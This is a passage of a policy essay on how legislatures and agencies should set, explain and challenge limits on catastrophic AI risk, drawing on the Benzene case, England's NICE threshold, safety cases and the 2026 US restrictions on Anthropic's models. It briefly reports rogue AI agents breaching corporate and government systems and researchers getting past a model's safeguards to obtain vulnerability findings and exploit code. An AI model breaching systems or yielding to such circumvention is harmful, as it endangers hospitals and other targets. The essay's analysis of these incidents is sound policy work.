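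The example also supports placing the burden of proof on developers. Before the test, the physicists who wanted to explode the bomb showed that the atmosphere was safe. If AI developers had to meet the same standard, they would have to wait, because nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for AI.

Another good reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. A policy that works across a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. Showing that an estimate of 10% is unreliable doesn't show that the true risk is small. A commenter on Hanania's article noticed that some forecasters may expect little harm because they expect governments to intervene, in which case their low forecasts can't show that intervention is unnecessary.

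Breakthrough is right that safeguards were off in the Hugging Face case, but Hugging Face was still harmed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, rogue agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A developer that tests a model badly can therefore harm outsiders before it releases anything.

On balance, the critics have a strong case against basing a law on a particular probability of extinction, but a much weaker one against restrictions based on dangers that testers can observe. Some of them support such restrictions. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball says he is sceptical of existential risk and opposes pauses, but wants the state to help manage catastrophic misuse, such as attacks on hospitals and power plants.

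The legislature needs to know how much the restriction would change the probability of catastrophe, so even a perfect estimate of that probability alone would not be enough. If the restriction cut the alarmed expert's estimate from 0.1 to 0.097, it would prevent an expected loss of $3 billion and cost $5 billion, so she should oppose it too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if something else happened first, remain a challenge.

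### Three ways to place the burden

If the evidence can't settle a dispute, the side with the burden of proof will probably lose. In the US Supreme Court's Benzene decision of 1980, the regulator bore that burden. In the late 1970s, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one. The Court struck down the new limit because OSHA hadn't first shown that the old level posed a significant risk.

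Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples to explain what makes a risk "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes was. These probabilities differ by a factor of a million, which leaves agencies room to argue about the risks in between. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though Stevens didn't demand anything close to scientific certainty and allowed cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

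The decision interpreted a workplace safety statute, so it doesn't govern AI, but a legislature could copy its test. For a catastrophe that killed everybody, the middle expert's estimate of 0.001 would match Stevens's example of a significant risk, while the lowest estimate of 0.00001 would fall between his examples of significant and insignificant risks. The regulator would still need evidence for its estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor would challenge it on that ground.

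Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA reissued the same limit in 1987, after workers had spent seven more years under the weaker one. It had estimated that exposure at the old level throughout a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA could at least draw on studies of workers who had become sick, but with a single global catastrophe, the evidence needed to satisfy a court could arrive too late to be useful.

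The developer bears the burden of proof under approval regulation, as American makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors already do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably allow a similar system for releasing AI models. Classifying AI research would be harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Who bears the burden under American law may therefore depend on whether the state restricts a product or a publication.

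Approval works for medicines partly because a company can give a drug to thousands of volunteers and count the side effects. No AI developer can run a trial showing that the risk of catastrophe is as low as one in a million, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. If a regulator instead had to prove that the risk of extinction was as high as one in ten, it couldn't do so either, and every model would go on sale. Whichever side bears the burden needs a standard it could meet, such as showing that safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack.

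A third approach is precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a mild version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives probably the strongest defence of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on Rawls, he argues that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond those the safe option offers, and can't accept some possible outcomes of the other options. The feared outcome must also be realistic.

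AI arguably meets the conditions that reliable probabilities are missing and that some outcomes are unacceptable. The condition that people care little about the potential gains is harder to meet, since those who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about such gains. A sceptic can also deny that extinction by AI is realistic. Gardiner's principle therefore requires the alarmed side to show a realistic pathway to extinction instead of a probability, though the two sides can still dispute the facts.

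Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that restrictions carry risks too. A government that forbids every activity that might do serious harm must also forbid its own bans, because banning a tool might do serious harm. Ball, for example, fears that a state that kept advanced AI for itself would hold an unprecedented instrument of tyranny.

This objection works well against the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. Gardiner can reply that often only one side meets his conditions. If release might kill everyone and a short delay would forgo a year of benefits, the worst outcomes aren't comparable. But the worst outcome of a permanent ban enforced by a powerful agency is hard to dismiss. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precaution against catastrophes, if officials also count the costs and dangers of the precaution.

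### Irreversibility and temporary restrictions

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify an irreversible step when better information is coming. Their example was the development of a wild area, which a government can postpone but can't undo.

The same reasoning applies to the three experts. Suppose a year's delay costs $0.5 billion of the model's $5 billion in benefits, and a year of testing has an 80% chance of revealing the danger if there is one and never gives a false alarm. The legislature releases the model after the year unless the tests reveal a danger. The table gives the expected value of each option in billions of dollars.

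| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Delay a year and test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −95 | −15.9 | 0 |

The delay is better than immediate release whenever the probability is above about 0.0006. The middle expert, who opposed the permanent restriction, supports the delay. The legislature would reach the same answer using either the median or the geometric mean of the estimates. The expert with the lowest estimate still objects, but by his own figures the delay costs about $0.5 billion, a tenth of what he would lose from a permanent restriction. A partial restriction can reduce that cost further, for example by letting hospital security staff use the model during the year.

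The case for a delay depends on learning something from it. If the tests had only a 5% chance of revealing the danger, a delay would be better than immediate release only if the probability of danger were above about 0.01, a higher threshold than the one for a permanent restriction. The 2023 forecasting project is discouraging, since one of its best questions would have closed only 5% of the gap between estimates by 2030. A delay is easier to defend when it has a narrower purpose, such as finding out whether the model can break into a replica hospital network or giving hospitals time to update their software.

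The sceptic can still object that other developers won't wait. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, says that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about six months and that dangerous capabilities eventually spread. A one-year delay for a single closed model could therefore last longer than it is useful. Casper thinks AI risk management makes disasters rarer and easier to endure, and a shorter delay might still do that.

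A second worry is that a temporary restriction will become permanent. In the example, a clean test would lower the alarmed expert's estimate only from 10% to about 2%, so she would ask for another year. The legislature can best prevent this by stating in advance which test result will end the restriction, and by having the restriction lapse unless the regulator justifies renewing it. The regulator's burden of proof can also grow over time. A realistic pathway to disaster might justify the first six months, while an extension would require evidence of significant risk, as in the Benzene decision.

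A sceptic can fairly object even to a restriction with a firm end date, because if every new model waits a year, the public is always a year behind the newest models.

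## What must be explained, to whom, and how the decision can be challenged

Even after a legislature settles who bears the burden of proof, many people may be unhappy with the result. People who doubt the danger may have to accept a delay, or people who would rather wait may have to accept a release. Either group can fairly ask how the officials decided and what would change their minds.

### Why people with power owe explanations

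The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks officials have the right to decide only if they can answer such questions. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) is mainly about software that helps decide matters such as bail, welfare payments and what people see online, but its argument starts from power in general. One person has power over another if she can shape his prospects, options or beliefs and he can't do the same to her. Lazar thinks such power always conflicts to some extent with freedom, equality and a community's ability to run its own affairs. Good results don't remove the conflict, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

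Anyone who governs others when the stakes are high must therefore meet two further standards. Lazar calls the first procedural legitimacy. The power must have limits, its rules must be public and treat like cases alike, and people must be able to challenge decisions and replace the decision-makers. The second standard is proper authority, meaning the right to exercise the power, which Lazar assumes must come from democratic authorisation. (Many other philosophers use "legitimacy" for this right.)

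Under the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the people who govern them meet both standards. Lazar imagines a town that wants 100 new litter constables. Software picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. You can't tell whether he is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over you. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which is doubtful if you don't know what you are agreeing to, and hard to withdraw if you can't tell whether it is still in force.

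People can check a decision only if officials can explain what rules and evidence they used and who authorised them to make it. Officials therefore have a duty to explain, which they owe mainly to the political community, though also to the person whose case they decided. If officials reach the right decision improperly, that person may have little to complain about, but everybody else still has a stake in how officials use their power. Officials don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked.

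The most questionable step is the claim that power is legitimate only if people can check it. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) describes Anthony, a conscript who looks hard for evidence that his country's war is just and finds none. The war is just, but only top politicians and diplomats know why. As Brinkmann says, forcing Anthony to fight is troubling, but one could argue that the order is legitimate and he just can't tell. Similarly, if a fire destroyed the records of a fair election, the winners wouldn't obviously lose their right to govern. A weaker version of Lazar's argument still holds. People who can't see how officials decided can't hold them to their own rules, so they have little reason to rely on secret power, even if it is sometimes legitimate.

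It is also debatable whether an AI developer governs anybody. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. A parliament that sets a risk limit clearly does that. A developer that sets its own limit governs its staff and customers, but the patient is neither. Online copyright, which Lazar also discusses, is a better parallel. Governments have left much of its enforcement to the big platforms, which remove too much material because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability. In Lazar's view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Laws that require AI developers to write and follow their own risk limits delegate a bigger decision, and the developers have incentives to do too little.

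Lazar accepts that explanations matter less in some cases. A patient may sensibly take a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials can show that it works, she has grounds to trust her doctor, and the doctor's interests match hers. None of these conditions holds when a developer decides how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. No trial can measure the risk, and the developer bears only part of the harm.

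### From one person's case to a rule for everybody

Lazar doesn't deny that individuals can also be owed explanations. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that they can in *The Right to Explanation*, beginning with the example of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. After 2009, the city used a complex, proprietary model to identify low-performing teachers, and those who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

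Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers the ability to tell decision-makers about your interests, adapt your behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions that they can't avoid.

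She distinguishes an official's motives from the causes of a decision and from the reasons that actually count in its favour, and argues for a right to explanations of the causes and the reasons. A fired teacher needs to know what lowered her score and why a low score is a good reason to fire anybody, much more than she needs to know what her manager was thinking.

A safety threshold doesn't single anyone out in this way. A patient may never learn that the hospital model played a part in the attack that harmed her, and if she dies, no correction will help her. She therefore benefits much less than the teacher from a chance to correct mistakes afterwards, and much more from a chance to influence the rule beforehand. She can't do much to adapt, although her hospital can update its software if somebody warns it. The developer's position is closer to the teacher's. It wants to know which result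 put its model over the threshold and what it could change.

A threshold is in one respect easier to explain than a large AI model's outputs. Nobody fully understands how the model reaches its outputs, but the people who set the threshold can state what they took into account. Their evidence about the model is still limited, and an honest explanation has to admit that. Lazar notes that researchers don't know why large models acquire certain abilities and can't predict which ones will appear next.

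### Four conditions, and England's threshold for medicines

A similar problem arose in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments and reasonable people disagreed about which principles should govern the refusals. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness", four conditions under which people who dislike a limit can still accept it as fair. The proposal suits AI because it was designed for private companies as well as public bodies.

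England's limit on what it will pay for the benefits of a medicine shows how the conditions work in practice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates medicines, and the National Health Service (NHS) must fund those NICE recommends. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. Until 2026, as NICE explains, a medicine could typically cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 above current care for each extra year of perfect health, or the equivalent, that it provided. A higher limit helps patients who need new drugs, but the money comes from care for other patients. Reasonable people would disagree about where to set this limit, as they would about a limit on AI risk.

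NICE chose the old range itself, and ministers had no power to change it. The UK government notes in its impact assessment that NICE had no explicit threshold when it was set up in 1999, and that the range it adopted in 2004 reflected its own past decisions. In December 2025, the UK announced a medicines deal with the US that included a higher threshold. The government then gave itself the power to direct NICE on the threshold alone, and on 31 March 2026 NICE raised the range to between £25,000 and £35,000, as ministers had decided. NICE has said it is right for the government to decide how much a tax-funded health service spends.

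Daniels and Sabin's first condition, publicity, requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and the reasons for them. NICE's range is public, so anyone can see that a drug costing £32,000 per QALY would normally have failed before and can pass now. The reasons for the change were less clear. According to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), a House of Lords committee found that the government hadn't provided enough information to make clear what the regulations were for and how it would implement them. To satisfy the publicity condition, decision-makers who set a capability threshold would have to publish the test score that triggers safeguards, along with how much risk that score allows and why they consider that risk acceptable.

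Under the relevance condition, the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people accept as bearing on the question. In the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026), ministers said that patients would get new treatments and that British medicines would enter the US without tariffs for at least three years. These exports are worth at least £5 billion a year. The benefit to patients is clearly relevant. Jobs and exports matter too, but a patient who waits longer for an operation because the NHS is paying more for drugs may not agree that they justify the harm to her health.

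The health economist Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, expects the US deal to cost the NHS around £3 billion. She cites York University research suggesting that the same money could produce 618,000 QALYs if the NHS spent it on prevention. That is about £4,900 per QALY, compared with the £35,000 that NICE may now accept for a new drug. Fair-minded people could still prefer the deal, but they would need to see this comparison first.

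In the AI case, the lives at risk and the attacks that defenders could prevent are relevant, but the developer's share price isn't. It is less clear whether tax revenue from the developer is relevant, and officials who rely on it should at least say so and give a figure.

The third condition is that people can challenge a decision and that decision-makers revise it when better evidence or arguments appear. The government held a five-week consultation on the new ministerial power, but it didn't ask whether £35,000 was the right upper limit. *Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that 76% of 203 respondents opposed ending NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction, though respondents to an open survey don't represent the country. The government ended the duty anyway. It argued that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult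 on a number that elected ministers decide, though NICE could still choose to consult on how to apply the number. That argument is only a reason for NICE not to consult on the number, and ministers could have consulted on it themselves.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the other three conditions, and Daniels and Sabin accept either voluntary or public regulation. In England this was Parliament's job. 38 MPs signed a motion to annul the regulations (UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care*, 2026), but the motion lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. On 15 April, a committee of both Houses reported that the regulations made unusual or unexpected use of the government's powers, but they had already been law for three weeks. AI companies' own frameworks are even weaker on this condition, because a company's board has to enforce them against its own management.

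The government's best argument was that the threshold is a matter of public policy, so elected ministers should set it, while NICE should keep control of its other methods. It rejected requests to let ministers direct those methods too. This is close to the arrangement in which a public body sets the acceptable risk level and experts estimate the risk. Edwards objects that NICE's independence protected the NHS from the drug industry, and the timing of the US deal lends some support to her objection. Ministers have a better claim than experts to choose the threshold, but a foreign government can threaten them with tariffs. A legislature that wants ministers or an agency to set AI risk levels could protect them somewhat from such pressure by requiring a published estimate of who gains and who loses, followed by a vote, before any change takes effect.

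### What an adequate explanation contains

A good test of an explanation is whether a competent critic could use it to show that the decision was wrong. "We carefully balanced safety and innovation" fails this test because no fact could contradict it. The table gives an invented example that would pass, in which an agency explains why it requires the developer to give the hospital model to hospital security teams a month before anyone else.

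| What to explain | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Deaths from delayed treatment in this country, but not leaked records or harm abroad |
| Level chosen | At most one extra death every ten years, compared with a world without the model |
| Evidence | The developer's analyst expects one extra death every twelve years, and an outside tester expects one every four |
| Alternatives rejected | A reporting duty, because hospitals need time to act on a report; a ban, because it would keep the model from defenders |
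| Value judgements | When competent estimates differ, the agency acts on the higher one; a death from an attack counts the same as a death that defenders could have prevented |
| Dissent | One of five board members would have allowed immediate release, because a month's delay leaves small clinics without the tool |
| What would change the decision | A third estimate below one death every ten years that both analysts accept, or proof that 95% of hospitals have updated their software |

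With this information, the alarmed citizen can object that the agency ignored leaked records, and the sceptic can object that acting on the higher estimate makes every decision stricter than the published level suggests. Neither could have raised these objections if the agency had published only the level and the result.

The evidence should also show whether a small change in the inputs would have changed the outcome, as Lazar wants explanations to do. Here it would, since the model meets the limit on one estimate but not on the other. Readers need to know this to judge how much confidence the decision deserves, but an agency will be tempted to leave it out because it makes the decision look arbitrary.

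Publishing the dissent, which agencies may want to leave out, shows the losing side that someone involved in the decision made their argument. It also gives the next board a starting point if the decision turns out badly. The Benzene decision is easier to judge because Justice Marshall's dissent is published alongside it.

### What different people need to know

The developer needs its explanation before the restriction takes effect, if possible. It should know the rule in advance, see the test results that count against its model, and have a chance to answer them. Suppose the agency says that the model solved 140 of 200 hacking tasks. The developer might show that the solutions to 60 of them were in the training data, and the score would then be much weaker evidence that the model could attack real hospitals.

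An expert reviewer needs everything, including access to the model, working attacks from the tests, and estimates that the agency or developer discarded. She has to check whether the result is sound, and a summary is of little use for that. If an analyst tried three sets of assumptions and reported only the one that put the estimated risk under the limit, the reviewer may be the only outsider who can discover it.

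Legislators gave the agency its power, so they need to know how it uses that power overall, including how many models it has delayed, how the delays harmed hospitals, and where its staff disagreed. They also need its value judgements, such as whether harm abroad should count, in a form they can vote on. A few members could receive the dangerous details in a confidential briefing, but they couldn't debate those details publicly, so the briefing shouldn't replace the published explanation.

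Lazar argues that the public should be told what a reasonably competent citizen needs to know to judge whether officials are using their power properly. Officials don't have to tailor the explanation to each person or describe every technical detail. For the hospital model, a page or two in plain language would probably be enough. It should cover what could go wrong, how much risk the agency allows, who decided, who disagreed and how to object. "One extra death every ten years" is more useful here than a probability per model-year. The full document should also be public, because journalists and patients' groups will read it on behalf of people who don't have time.

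### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

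*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four types. The developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first two would matter most for the hospital model, since the danger comes mainly from criminals.

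A safety case for the hospital model might have the main claim that release adds at most one death every ten years. The developer would have to support at least four smaller claims: its tests brought out the model's full abilities, the safeguards stop most misuse, criminals won't quickly find a way around them, and hospitals can cope with the attacks that remain. A critic can then dispute the third claim without disputing the rest. The structure also shows how doubts about each claim combine. If the main claim depends on all four, and each is independent and has a 90% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 66% chance of being right.

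But the number in the main claim comes from outside the safety case, so the safety case can't show that one death every ten years is acceptable. A safety case also usually includes little about benefits, so someone who reads only the safety case won't learn how many attacks security staff could have prevented with the model.

Developers also have a reason to argue that their models are safe. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily do the same. One remedy is to pay a separate team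 to write the strongest case that the model is unsafe, and publish it alongside the safety case.

### What officials can keep secret

An agency shouldn't publish details that would help criminals, such as a working attack on hospital software, the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, or a list of clinics that still run the vulnerable version. But it can publish the acceptable risk level, the harms it counted, the value judgements, the dissent and the name of whoever made the decision, because none of these would help anyone attack a hospital's software.

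The difficult details are those that would help both attackers and defenders. If an agency reveals that a model can break into a certain type of patient-record system, even without saying how, criminals learn where to look, but hospitals need to know too. Security researchers often handle this by telling the software's maker first and publishing later, commonly after 90 days. An agency could do the same, and set a publication date for each detail when it decides to withhold it. Otherwise, officials may keep information secret long after it has stopped being dangerous.

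A developer may also want to protect trade secrets, but this is a weaker reason for secrecy, because publication would harm only the developer, while secrecy prevents the public from checking a risk it has to bear. The model that Washington used to assess teachers was proprietary, and so is the software that Lazar says US courts use to help decide who stays in jail before trial. In both cases, commercial secrecy kept people from understanding decisions that seriously affected their lives. An agency could let the developer keep the training method confidential, but not the results of safety tests.

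Where secrecy is justified, independent reviewers can examine the evidence on the public's behalf. Neither the developer nor the agency should choose or pay them. They should see everything, publish their conclusion and any disagreements among them, and say what kind of material the agency withheld and whether it had good reason to. Anthony the conscript lacks roughly this kind of review. If a panel he had reason to trust had seen the secret evidence and found the war just, he would still be taking its word, but he would no longer depend entirely on the people ordering him to fight.

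Reviewers can check facts on the public's behalf, such as whether the test results support the estimate of one death every four years. Once the public has that estimate, it can judge for itself whether that is too many deaths, so reviewers can't make that judgment on its behalf.

### Whether giving reasons makes people accept a decision

Researchers have tested how explanations affect the perceived legitimacy of decisions and procedures. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2014) described to people how school representatives had made a decision, and varied how open the process was. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but representatives who met behind closed doors and carefully justified the decision afterwards generally won as much acceptance. Letting people see the process won more acceptance only when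 the discussion came close to an ideal of democratic deliberation.

*Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), an earlier experiment by de Fine Licht, found, however, that openness about how officials set priorities in public health care tended to reduce trust in the health service, possibly because people had not known that officials were rationing care at all. An agency that publishes "one extra death every ten years" should expect a similar reaction from people who assumed that the number was zero.

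People mostly accept decisions they like, whatever the procedure. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Lindholm (2019) drew on many experiments, some with imaginary decisions and some with real ones. They found that fair procedures increase acceptance, but that getting the outcome one wanted had by far the strongest effect. A good explanation from the agency probably won't make the sceptic like a delay.

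*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978) suggests why people's acceptance of a reason is a poor guide to its quality. In the experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had people ask to go ahead of someone at a university photocopier. Some gave no reason, some gave a real one (being in a rush), and some gave an empty one (needing to make copies).

| Favour asked | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
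|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The experiment involved only 120 people and measured compliance, not perceived legitimacy. Still, giving an empty reason for a small favour raised agreement by 33 percentage points, about as much as giving a real one. An empty reason made no difference when the favour was large, which is more encouraging for a subject as serious as catastrophic risk. But most people will never look closely at a capability threshold, so they may treat an announcement about one like the small favour and accept an empty reason for it.

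None of these results shows when a decision is legitimate. If a careful justification after a closed meeting satisfies people, a company that decided for bad reasons can satisfy them with one too. Lazar distinguishes the feeling of understanding from justified understanding, and notes that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics. An agency that judged its explanations by polls would learn to write explanations that reassure people.

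It would then be close to rationalisation, in which people decide for one reason and publish another. Lazar distinguishes a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is acceptable whether or not anybody acted on them, from an explanation, which describes how and why people made it. If a developer releases the hospital model because a rival is about to launch, and then publishes a sound argument about benefits to defenders, it has justified the release without explaining it. The benefits may be real, but the argument doesn't help outsiders predict what the developer will do next time, if it faces the same rival but the release wouldn't benefit defenders.

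The NICE case shows how to look for this. Ministers pointed out that the threshold had not changed in over two decades. That is a good reason to review it, but the bottom of the range rose by 25% and the top by 17%, while British prices have risen by far more than either since 2004. Inflation therefore doesn't explain the new figures or why ministers acted that winter. The deal with the US, which ministers didn't hide, does at least explain the timing.

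An agency can make rationalisation harder by recording its provisional reasons before the test results arrive and publishing them with the decision. Outsiders can then compare the provisional reasons with the decision and check whether the agency applies the same reasons in other cases. If it delays one company's model because hospitals need a month to prepare, it should also delay an equally dangerous model from a company it favours.

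### Appeals, reviews and expiry dates

Someone who finds a mistake in an explanation needs a way to get it corrected. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. According to Lazar, it took a class action against the government to reveal that the system had estimated debts by averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied.

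An appeal against a threshold decision should go to people who didn't make the decision. They could overturn it if the agency got the facts wrong, misapplied its own rule, ignored an important harm or benefit, or failed to follow the proper procedure. They shouldn't replace the acceptable risk level with one they prefer, because that would give the value judgement to an unelected tribunal. Complaints that the level itself, such as one death every ten years, is too high or too low should go to the legislature.

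Developers can appeal against restrictions and have the money and motive to do so, but patients usually cannot appeal against a release. If only one side can appeal, an agency that wants to avoid appeals will learn to favour that side. Letting every patient appeal would stop most releases, so it is better to give the right to a few recognised groups, such as a patients' association and a body that represents hospitals.

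The law must also specify what happens during the appeal. Extending a delay by a few weeks usually does only moderate harm. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the appeal will be pointless unless publication waits. If it plans to offer the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, release can more reasonably go ahead. In either case the appeal needs a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, or each side will try to win by prolonging it.

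Parliament's treatment of the NICE regulations shows how timing can weaken a challenge. The regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, but MPs and peers had until 27 April to object, and the remaining motions lapsed two days later. *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (New Statesman, 2026), written by a campaigner, announced the first step of a legal challenge in May. By then NICE had recommended two cancer drugs under the new threshold, and reversing the change would have meant telling patients that the NHS might no longer pay for such drugs. An AI limit that a minister loosens before anyone can object would be at least as hard to restore.

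Even a decision that nobody appeals can become outdated. NICE's range stayed the same for 22 years, partly because, as the UK government pointed out, there was no clear mechanism for changing it. AI models change much faster than medicines, so a capability threshold probably needs a review at least once a year. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as a serious attack, a new way around the safeguards, or the discovery that a test doesn't measure what testers thought it did.

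A review should compare earlier predictions with what happened, and reviewers already have predictions to check for the new medicines threshold. NICE expected the threshold to allow three to five more medicines a year. In November 2026, the drug industry's trade body estimated that it could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The campaigner in the New Statesman cites the health economist Karl Claxton, who expects tens of thousands of extra deaths a year because the NHS will have less money for other care. A review that counted only the patients who received new drugs would make the change look like a success even if Claxton was right. Reviewers of the hospital model would similarly have to look for attacks that security staff prevented as well as those that succeeded.

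An expiry date is a stronger safeguard against outdated rules. It suits a restriction on a particular model, but not the acceptable risk level. If the level lapsed, there would be no limit until the legislature agreed on a new one, and developers who wanted no limit would only have to prevent agreement. The old level should therefore stay in force until a new one replaces it.

### Reasons for loosening a limit

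An agency can raise a capability threshold without accepting more risk. If hospitals replace their old software, or if safeguards improve from stopping 80% of misuse to stopping 99%, a more capable model may be no more dangerous than its predecessor was. The agency then has a good reason to raise the threshold and mainly has to show that the facts have changed. Better tests can also justify raising it if they show that earlier tests exaggerated what a model could do against a real network.

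Raising the acceptable risk level is different, because it allows more people to die. There could be good reasons to do it. The benefits might have grown, for example if the model prevents far more attacks than anyone expected. Or the public might have changed how it weighs safety against other things, and elected a legislature that agrees. But raising the level for these reasons isn't a technical adjustment, and the agency shouldn't be able to present it as one.

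A period without disasters is usually a poor reason to conclude that the risk is low. Suppose officials think it equally likely that the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 100 or one in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe should reduce their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 47.5%, because even at one in 100, such a decade is about 90% likely. A decade of records is much better evidence about small, frequent attacks, because a rise from 10 to 20 a year would soon show up.

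It is also a bad sign if a developer proposes to loosen a limit just as its own model is about to exceed it. The proposal may still be right, because people often notice that a limit is badly designed only when a model gets close to it. But someone other than the developer should decide. The new limit could apply only to later models, unless the developer can show with evidence that predates its model that the old limit was mistaken.

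Competition is harder to judge as a reason for accepting more risk. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge has less force for a legislature, which can bind every developer in its country. If the rivals are abroad and beyond its authority, the legislature may have to accept more risk than it would like. It should then tell the public how much more risk it is accepting, and what agreement with the other country would allow it to restore the old limit.

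## The United States restrictions of 2026 judged by these tests

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline and then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. In August it finished a framework for reviewing such models before release, and decided to keep it secret. All three actions were mainly about hacking, so they resemble the hospital case more closely than anything else a government has done.

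### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given officials 90 days to assess a model. The signed version allows up to 30 days.

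The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order mentions only release to partners, although news reports often say the 30 days come before public release. It sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners.

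The order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so it created no power to block a model. But it left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and an agency could still use a power it already claimed, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the order.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

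According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended access for everyone.

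Reports differ on whether this lasted 18 or 19 days because some count until the export controls ended and others until users regained access to Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the controls from 12 June, when users lost access, to 30 June, and the return of access to 1 July. Some US organisations regained Mythos earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

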